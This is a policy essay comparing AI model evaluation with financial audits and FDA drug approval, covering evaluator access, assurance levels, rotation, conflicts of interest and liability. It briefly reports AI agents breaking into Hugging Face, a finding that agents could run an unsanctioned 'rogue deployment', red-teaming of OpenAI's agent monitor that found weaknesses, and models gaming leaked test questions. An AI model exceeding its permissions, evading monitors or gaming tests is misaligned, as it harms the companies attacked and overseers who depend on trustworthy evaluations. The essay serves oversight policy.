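Suppose a company won't let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse. Under international standards, the auditor must ask the managers to lift the restriction, then take the matter to the board. If the company still refuses and the stock is important, the auditor qualifies its opinion. If the missing evidence could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion or resigns.

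Any of these outcomes hurts the company. Lenders often require a clean opinion as a condition of a loan. In the United States, the SEC generally won't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has qualified its opinion for lack of evidence, and a company without acceptable accounts can lose its stock exchange listing. If the auditor leaves, the company must publicly report the departure within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements.

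When a company hides a warehouse from its auditor, the auditor does not have to prove that the warehouse is empty and can hold the concealment against the company. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same by drawing an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

### What a clean opinion promises

A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which auditing standards define as high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. An error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who read the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at about 5% of profit before tax, so a company that earned €100 million could have €4 million of errors in its accounts and still get a clean opinion. A cheaper check, called a "review", gives only limited assurance. The reviewer asks questions, compares figures and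 reports that they found nothing to suggest a serious error.

The "expectations gap" is accountants' term for the difference between what auditors promise in a clean opinion and what the public reads into it. Part of the gap comes from readers who want more than any affordable audit could deliver, such as certainty that no senior manager has forged a document. But auditors also sometimes fall short of their own standards, and can then blame the expectations gap.

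Brundage and colleagues observe that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They conclude that an AI auditing system must either openly exclude some kinds of deception or require unusually deep access and effort. People can easily expect too much of AI testing as well, since "a government institute tested this model" sounds to most people like "this model is safe".

### The FDA's gate

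The FDA's power to refuse approval gives it more leverage than an auditor has. A company must supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works, normally from well-controlled trials, and show that the drug is safe enough for its intended use. If the evidence falls short, the FDA tells the company what is missing.

FDA statisticians have the records of individual patients, so they can try other methods of analysis and look at what happened to patients who dropped out. The FDA also sees trials that companies never published in a journal. Inspectors visit clinics to compare the submitted figures with the original medical records, and a company that refuses an inspection breaks the law.

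Inspection can reveal things that no reanalysis of the data would. In 2002, FDA inspectors visited the clinic that had enrolled the most patients in a large trial of the antibiotic Ketek and found signs of fraud. The doctor who ran the clinic later went to prison. She had made up data, and if she had done so more carefully, the data could have passed a statistical check.

### Wirecard: a right that nobody used

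Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. Its accounts showed large sums held for it by trustees in Asian banks, supposedly as security for business done through partner companies. The accounting firm EY gave Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for about a decade.

EY, Wirecard's auditor, had a legal right to evidence. Auditors normally check a company's cash by writing directly to its bank, which replies directly to them so that the company cannot alter the answer. According to the Financial Times, EY failed for more than three years to do this with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

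After press reports of false accounting, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that much of the partner business existed, partly because it had not received the documents it needed. By then Wirecard was claiming that €1.9 billion was in two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks told EY that the documents showing this money were false, and EY would not sign Wirecard's financial statements. Wirecard announced the problem on June 18, its shares fell by more than 60% that day, and it filed for insolvency a week later.

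EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries. This was partly fair, because someone inside at least one of the Philippine banks had helped to produce a false certificate, and a forger might have fooled a more careful auditor too. But writing to the bank in Singapore earlier would have taken almost no effort. EY had the access that could have given its audit a high sensitivity in the formula for clean reports, but it did not carry out the test. It also had the power to withhold its opinion, and when it did so after asking the right banks, that brought Wirecard down within days.

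### Aducanumab: good data and a disputed decision

The FDA had all the data it needed on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, but its own experts disagreed about what to do with them. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on a placebo in one trial but did no better in the other.

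An FDA statistician argued that the evidence did not show a benefit. In November 2020 the agency asked a committee of outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using a faster route that allows approval if a drug changes a biological sign that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but the trials had not settled whether this helped patients. Three advisers resigned, and congressional investigators later criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen before the decision.

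The FDA's reliance on amyloid looked better after two other amyloid-removing drugs modestly slowed patients' decline in trials. Aducanumab sold poorly, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

Access let outsiders follow the argument, though it did not settle it. The FDA published the statistician's objections and the advisers' votes, so doctors and insurers could make up their own minds, and many did not go along with the approval. If the FDA had reached the same decision in secret, they would have had much less information to judge it by.

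### What AI evaluators get to see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions or tasks and read its responses. Such testing can reveal a dangerous ability, but it can't reliably show that none exists, because nobody can try every possible question. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse.

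Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, which may include its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) or the probability it gave to each possible next word. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to a question, an evaluator that asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). An evaluator that can read the probabilities can estimate that 1 in 1,000 chance directly.

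White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the whole model, including its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). The evaluator can then search for internal signs of deception or alter the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal.

Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, internal test results, records of decisions, and versions of the model trained without the usual refusals. It is the closest thing in AI to an auditor's right to read a company's minutes and question its staff.

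These terms are not yet standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts seeing the chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as gray-box. A report that mentions only "black-box testing" could therefore mean tests with or without access to the chain of thought.

Deeper access should interest optimists about AI as well as pessimists. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and check whether they interpreted it correctly.

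All of this access is less useful when evaluators have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most tests. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually use their existing tools to find only the obvious problems, and they rarely have time to design a new test or repair a broken one.

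Smaller obstacles use up some of those days. Brundage and colleagues list tight limits on the number of questions, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers that update the model halfway through or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. If the evaluator doesn't notice the switch, its report will describe a different model from the one people will use.

### Four levels of assurance

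Since audits can differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each one with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They want level 1 as the minimum for all advanced AI, and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly black-box access, with some internal information | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; hidden models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
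| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records, interviews | Carelessness; favourable results picked from many; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
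| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even through fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose guesses. The top two levels did not exist when they wrote in January 2026, but they thought that with heavy investment the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027.

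They equate the reasonable assurance of a financial audit with level 2. The best AI testing of 2025 reached only level 1, so it provided less assurance than an ordinary company's financial audit. At level 1, the auditor largely takes the developer's statements at face value, much as EY did with Wirecard's screenshots. Even level 2 assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor, so a clean report below level 3 gives a pessimist who suspects such deception little reason to be reassured.

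### Deeper access in 2026

Access improved during 2026, though developers still granted it by choice. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

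The companies had no right to approve the public report, a change from some of METR's earlier contracts. But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company began and withdrew. A listed company could not part with its auditor in secret. The companies could also redact any information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions.

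Later in the year, outsiders got deeper access to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to get past the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October. It also reviewed two parts of a risk report by Anthropic, in October and November.

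These projects covered company practices as well as single models, which is more than most testing covered in 2025. But they lasted days or weeks, and level 2 requires months. METR wants outside experts to have more access after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it has asked for them to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The nearest equivalent is the FDA's power to demand records for each patient, and no AI evaluator has a similar legal power.

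### The American framework that nobody may read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary system for examining new AI models. Under the order, the government runs classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days.

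In the order's text, the period comes before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may get it before the public does. Press reports generally described the period as 30 days before public release. The order also rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence or permit, so access is voluntary.

The government finished the details by its deadline at the start of August. It would not disclose them, say who had seen them or say when companies would use them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Developers went to Washington to look at a draft. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one part of the plan, an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download. The framework was still unpublished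 in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Critics came from left and right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage and could let big ones capture the process. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that developers of open models had largely been left out of the preview.

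There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass leaked questions and an attacker could learn something from them. But this does not justify hiding which dangers the government tests for or what happens when it finds one. The FDA publishes guidance on what evidence it expects while keeping a company's manufacturing secrets confidential, and an auditor works to public standards while the client's books stay private. If the government hides its rules, people outside it have little reason to be reassured by a clean result.

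The arrangement is also less voluntary than it looks. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government subjected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. After that, a developer may hesitate to decline an invitation. Such pressure can get officials access, but it gives other evaluators no rights, and companies cannot predict when officials will use it.

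### Three bills and two company proposals

Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, none of which was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's drug approval process, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power can get most of what it asks for, since it can withhold approval until it has seen enough. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make a decision to block a model harder to predict and easier to dispute. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators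 inside the companies, where they might notice a problem long before release. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares proposals from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examine every frontier model before release. Under this plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Khan argues that OpenAI's version would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to meet its deadlines.

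### Trade secrets, stolen weights and delay

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator that sees how a developer filtered its training data learns something a competitor would pay for, and if it works for several developers, it may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even gray-box access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's internal structure from its word probabilities.

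Companies in other industries routinely share similar secrets under restrictions. Before a merger, for instance, a "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files if its members stay out of decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, including document review on the developer's premises and legal penalties for leaks. Trade secrets therefore justify limits on who sees the evidence and where, but they are a weak reason to withhold it from everyone.

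Stolen weights are a more serious danger, because a thief would have the entire model and could remove its safeguards. A small non-profit may find it harder than a large developer to keep out a foreign intelligence service. But an evaluator can study much of a model's inner workings without holding a copy, by sending instructions to the developer's servers or by working on site. Engineers are also building sealed computing environments that hide the test from the developer and prevent the evaluator from taking the model. Anthropic and AISI have tried one, according to Brundage and colleagues, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

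Such environments also help protect the evaluator's secrets. If a test runs on a developer's ordinary servers, the developer may be able to record the questions, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on them. A model trained on the questions could pass the test without becoming any safer.

Delay is the hardest objection to answer by technical means. Worries about American competitiveness led the White House to postpone a signing ceremony planned for May, and the final order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A month can be a large part of the time a model leads the market. Developers also keep changing a model before release, so an early test may examine a different version from the one customers get.

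When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's proposal, the model would go on sale if the evaluator missed its deadline, so a developer could gain by answering the evaluator's questions slowly. A fairer rule might pause the countdown whenever the evaluator is waiting for something it has requested from the developer. Developers would still suffer if the regulator were understaffed, and a start-up would suffer more than a company with several other products to sell.

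### A qualified opinion on an AI model

An AI evaluator could borrow the grades of audit opinion without waiting for a new law. It would need a definite claim from the developer to examine, and it would have to disclose the terms on which it worked. An opinion on an imaginary model might read as follows:

> The developer states that Model M gives no significant help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. We tested the model for 20 working days. Except for the possible effect of the matter described below, our results support this statement with limited assurance. We asked for a version of the model without its training to refuse dangerous requests, but the developer did not provide one. The released version refused 60% of our questions, and we could not determine whether it was capable of answering them. Our opinion therefore does not cover what the model could do if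 someone removed its safeguards.

If the evaluator had access to the missing version, it might give a clean opinion. It might instead find that untrained people using the model got much further than people without it, and issue an adverse opinion that the developer's statement is wrong. If it had only three days with the public version, it should disclaim an opinion, however reassuring the results.

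METR has taken a small step in this direction. Its report on the four companies opens with a statement that, except where noted, it left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. METR calls a statement with exceptions "qualified", and it describes the choice as a subjective judgement. Accountants have the same difficulty with materiality, but they have shared rules of thumb and decades of disputed cases to guide them.

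Pessimists could learn from a qualified opinion what the evaluator was not allowed to examine, and optimists could learn which alarming possibilities the evaluator had not demonstrated. Such an opinion would put much less pressure on a developer than on a listed company, because no lender or stock exchange yet demands a clean opinion on a model. Government buyers and insurers could start demanding one, but they would first have to agree on what counts as "significant help" to someone making a weapon.

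## Rotation and cooling-off periods

The more access an evaluator has, the more time its staff spend with the developer's staff. The evaluator's staff learn how the systems work, which improves their tests, but they also make friends and get used to the company's way of seeing things. Financial auditing has rules to limit this familiarity. Partner rotation replaces the person who leads the audit after a fixed number of years but lets the accounting firm keep the client, while firm rotation replaces the whole firm.

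A cooling-off period is a minimum wait before someone may move between an examiner and a company it examines. It restricts people's choice of employer, and it would not stop an accounting firm from keeping the same client for a century. (Accountants also use the phrase for the years a partner must spend away from a client after rotating off.)

### Familiarity and inexperience

An auditor who has approved a company's accounting for a debt six years in a row has a stake in it, because objecting in the seventh year means admitting that the earlier opinions were doubtful. By then the auditor may also know the company's managers well enough to be reluctant to accuse them of anything.

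A limit on an auditor's tenure can help even before it expires. An auditor who knows that a competitor will soon go through the files has a reason to leave nothing embarrassing in them, and has less future income from the client to protect. Andersen had audited Enron for about 16 years when Enron collapsed, and Andersen's partners were hoping for still larger fees. If they had had only one year left as Enron's auditor, they would have had less to lose by annoying the client.

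Auditors know a client least when they are new to it. They haven't learned where the odd transactions are, and they depend on explanations from managers whose reliability they cannot yet judge. Rotation may therefore reduce concealment but also make auditors less likely to detect problems.

The benefit of rotating evaluators depends a lot on how fast newcomers learn. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a long-serving evaluator detects 90% of dangers but softens or hides 40% of those it detects. It accurately reports 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all dangers. A newcomer that detects 70% and softens or hides 20% of those reports 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, about the same. If the newcomer detects only 50%, it reports 40%.

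### The American and European limits

In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews that work must both step down after five years, and they may not return for another five. The accounting firm can stay as long as the client wants. Deloitte and its predecessors have audited Procter & Gamble since 1890.

Congress considered firm rotation while writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour, but Congress left it out. In August 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, asked for public comment on the idea, including whether a limit should apply only to relationships of more than ten years or only to the largest audits (PCAOB, 2011). Its chairman, James Doty, called firm rotation a "counterweight" to the conflict created by clients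 paying their auditors, in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (Doty, 2011).

A House committee voted 52–0 for a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring auditor rotation, Compliance Week reported. The full House passed it by 321 to 62 in July 2013, "with applause from many public companies, investors and auditors", according to *U.S. House of Representatives Blocks Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2013) by Marcum, an accounting firm. Accounting Today's *House Approves Bill Banning Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* reports that a PCAOB spokeswoman protested that the board had only asked for views. The bill never became law, but the board gave up the project in early 2014.

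The European Union, by contrast, has since 2016 limited an accounting firm to ten years as auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer, after which the firm may not audit it again for four years. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it hires two firms to audit it jointly. Germany abolished its extensions after the Wirecard scandal. That reform might not have exposed the fraud any sooner, because EY was still in its first ten years as auditor when it failed to write to the Singapore bank.

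### Studies of what rotation does

Partner rotation seems to do little harm, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used PCAOB data to follow the audit partners of a large sample of American listed companies. They found that audit quality did not decline on average over a partner's term, and they found little sign that a successor's fresh look improved it. Fees rose over the term while hours fell.

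*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) did find an improvement in China, using unusual data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their profits. Auditors required corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The increase in the last year is what we would expect if partners tidy up their work before somebody else sees it.

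Firm rotation looks more costly. Italy has required it for decades, with a limit of nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms charged 16% less than the outgoing ones although they worked 17% more hours, and later raised their fees. Audited profits were of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than in later years.

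These studies mostly infer audit quality from patterns in the accounts, such as unusually large estimates that depend on managers' judgement. Such patterns are a weak guide to whether an auditor would catch a fraud like Enron's, and a fraud that no auditor ever found would not be recorded as fraud in their data.

The pollution audits in Gujarat are harder for supporters of rotation to explain. False reports were common there even though auditors could audit the same plant for only three years, a much tighter limit than Europe's. The plant chose each new auditor from the same cheap market. A successor who also wanted to please the plant had no reason to expose the predecessor, so the prospect of being replaced did not deter false reporting. Rotation can leave every incentive to be lenient in place if the same party still chooses the auditor.

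### Fifteen to thirty models in five years

A five-year term covers five sets of annual accounts, but it would cover many more AI models. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If four or five developers built most of them, each produced roughly three or four a year, or 15 to 20 in five years. OpenAI has moved faster lately, going from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra in about the second half of 2026. At that pace, it would produce around 30 in five years.

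Changing evaluators with each release would bring in a new one every two to four months, so the developer would always be dealing with a newcomer. Each newcomer would have to spend part of an already short testing period setting up, often on a single connection shared with other testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes this arrangement as common.

Newcomers also need private tests, which can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

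METR's *Progress Report* (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of a single model at its public release, at least for the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own. If evaluators worked this way, a term of several years would include a manageable number of assessments, and rotation would work more as it does in accounting.

Replacing only the lead assessor is much less disruptive than replacing the whole organisation, which keeps its tools and its knowledge of the developer. It would also help with the new problem of assessors who work inside a developer's offices and grow close to its staff. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*,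 Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about auditors who go to the Friday drinks and find that "the staffers become almost your friends". In the same article, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The American nuclear regulator always has inspectors stationed at power plants, but moves each one on after seven years at most. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner, perhaps after a year or two.

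A new lead assessor from the same small organisation may not take a very fresh look, though. An accounting firm with offices around the world can appoint someone who doesn't know the previous lead, but at METR the successor probably worked near the previous lead and may have helped to write the last report.

Using two evaluators at once provides a second opinion and keeps the first evaluator's experience. If each would find and report 54% of dangers, as in the example above, and their failures were unrelated, together they would report 1 − 0.46² ≈ 79%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because evaluators use similar methods and all want to keep their access.

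Anthropic already works with several evaluators at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But METR concentrates on whether developers could lose control of their models, while SecureBio specialises in biological risks, so together they provide only one opinion on each danger. An independent second opinion would require both to test for the same danger and write their findings before seeing each other's.

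### Who could take over

Financial auditing has four giant firms, each with more than 200,000 people, and companies still complain about the lack of choice. Brundage and colleagues counted a few hundred specialists in AI evaluation in January 2026. More than 100 of them were technical staff at AISI, by far the largest team, while Apollo Research had only 15 to 20 people.

METR had 35 staff in August and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find the people. In November METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. The field has probably grown since January, but the total is likely still in the hundreds.

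Demand has grown faster, because all six companies in the White House accord now need outside auditors, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). If a firm limit removed METR from all four developers in its risk report at once, AISI would be the only clearly larger team left, and it answers to a government. So does its American counterpart, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). CAISSI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

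Large consultancies could add capacity. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), a combined total several times AISI's annual budget. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so pessimists may see it as part of the industry. Optimists may have the opposite complaint about the non-profits. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of some METR staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe. Replacing METR with another group from the same circles would do little to reassure optimists.

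### People who change sides

An auditor who hopes to work for a client may go easy on it, and one who has already moved there knows how to evade the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. The European Union makes leading audit partners wait two years before taking a senior job at a listed client. Friendships with former colleagues can outlast both periods. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had joined from its auditor, Andersen, in 1991, ten years before Enron collapsed.

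People move in both directions between AI developers and the organisations that evaluate them. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR in 2022. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming research director at AISI. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. Nobody has shown that the relationship affected the findings, but it can still make the investigation appear less independent.

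AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers make good evaluators. Both points are true, and they are why most of the evaluators' published rules rely on disclosure and recusal. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a policy of excluding anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer, but lists no waiting period. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Government institutes have some additional rules. British civil servants, for example, may need approval before joining a company they have dealt with, and the government can make them wait for up to two years.

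Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between developers and auditors, but accept that long ones could be too restrictive. They suggest that people who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer. This can be difficult for former employees because many developers are private companies, whose shares may be hard to sell quickly, so someone may still own shares when the cooling-off period ends.

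At the current pace, a developer would make three to six releases during a year's wait, and much of what the person knew would be out of date. A ban on later jobs at any developer could also discourage young researchers from becoming evaluators, since developers are the field's richest employers. A narrower rule would have smaller drawbacks. Someone who left OpenAI could be kept off assessments of OpenAI for a year but still assess the other five companies in the accord. An employee who left on bad terms, or who hoped for a job at a rival, might need to stay off more assessments. An evaluator who starts discussing a job with a developer should leave that developer's assessment the same day, as American accountants must when they discuss a job with a client.

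Compulsory rotation of evaluation organisations is not justified while there are so few of them. The field would lose experience it cannot replace, and if developers chose the successors, evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation would do little to make evaluations more honest. Regularly changing the lead assessor is practical now, as is using a second evaluator for the most serious dangers. A strict limit on how long an organisation can evaluate the same developer might become justified once several unrelated organisations can test for the same danger equally well and someone other than the developer chooses the next one.

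## Liability and inspection of the auditors

Rotation limits how close an examiner gets to the company it examines. Legal liability and inspection make it costly for the examiner to sign a clean report that is false.

Gatekeeper liability is an examiner's legal responsibility to people harmed by relying on its opinion. Lawyers call auditors gatekeepers because a company can't sell shares on an American stock exchange until an outside auditor has certified its accounts. If the accounts are false, investors can sue the auditor as well as the company.

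The company is separately liable for its own conduct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, a legal group and a law firm brought a class action under a California computer fraud law. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI, Duball reports. Gatekeeper liability would arise only if somebody sued an evaluator for approving those agents.

A regulator can fine auditors or ban them from the profession for careless work, even if the accounts happened to be right and nobody was harmed. Auditors can also lose clients because of a damaged reputation, without any action by a court or regulator.

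### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor could gain G, mostly in future fees, by giving a clean report that it knows to be false. Let p be the chance that somebody exposes it, L the legal cost if they do, and R the value of the business it would then lose. The false report pays if

G > p(L + R)

As an invented example, suppose a client is worth $30 million in future profit to an audit firm, and exposure of a false report would cost the firm $200 million in court and $300 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected cost is 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million, so the false report is profitable. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $50 million, which is more than the client is worth. Doubling the chance of exposure deters the firm as much as doubling both losses would.

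The same condition applies to careless work, where G is the money saved by skipping a check. The condition leaves out conscience and assumes that auditors can estimate their chance of getting caught, which is doubtful.

The risk of losing everything did not deter Andersen, even though the $52 million that Enron paid it in 2000 was just over 0.5% of its worldwide revenue. The partners on the Enron account had more to gain from keeping the client than the rest of the firm did, and they bore only a small part of the risk.

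In the example above, suppose the lead partner would earn an extra $2 million over the years by keeping the client, and 500 partners share the firm's losses equally. At a 10% chance of exposure, the firm's expected loss is $50 million and his share is $100,000, so he gains on average from the false report even though the firm loses. Exposure would have to cost him more than $20 million to deter him, but his share of the firm's $500 million loss is only $1 million.

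Losing Enron as a client would have hurt the career of David Duncan, who led its audit at Arthur Andersen. A bad audit would mostly harm the firm's roughly 85,000 employees, most of whom had never worked on the account. The firm's specialists could have protected the firm's reputation if they had been able to overrule Duncan, but they could only advise him. A ban from the profession changes a partner's incentives far more than a larger fine on the firm would, and so does giving the final decision to colleagues whose pay doesn't depend on the client.

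METR probably has less of this problem because it has only a few dozen staff, and nearly all of them would suffer if it lost its reputation. The problem could be severe at a consultancy the size of Accenture.

### The prosecution of Andersen

Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents, not for the audits themselves. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and the judge later fined it $500,000, which was trivial for a firm of its size. But a convicted felon may not audit listed companies, and many of Andersen's large clients had already left after the indictment.

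In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone at the firm knew they were doing wrong. By then the firm, which had once employed 28,000 people in the United States, had about 200 employees.

Other accounting firms learned from the case that they could lose all their business. It also left only four firms big enough to audit the largest multinationals, and governments have been afraid of losing another. In August 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor instead of putting it on trial. If the big firms now believe that no government would close them, R is smaller than Andersen's collapse suggests, and fines and damages would have to be larger to make up for it.

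### What investors can sue an auditor for

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, the document with which a company offers new securities to the public, contained a false or misleading statement that mattered. Investors who bought those securities need not prove that the auditor meant to deceive anyone, and usually need not show that they read the accounts. The auditor can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts. The burden of proving this falls on the auditor, which holds the working papers.

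Section 11 makes an auditor liable only for the parts of the registration statement it certified. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, and buyers must show that their securities came from that offering.

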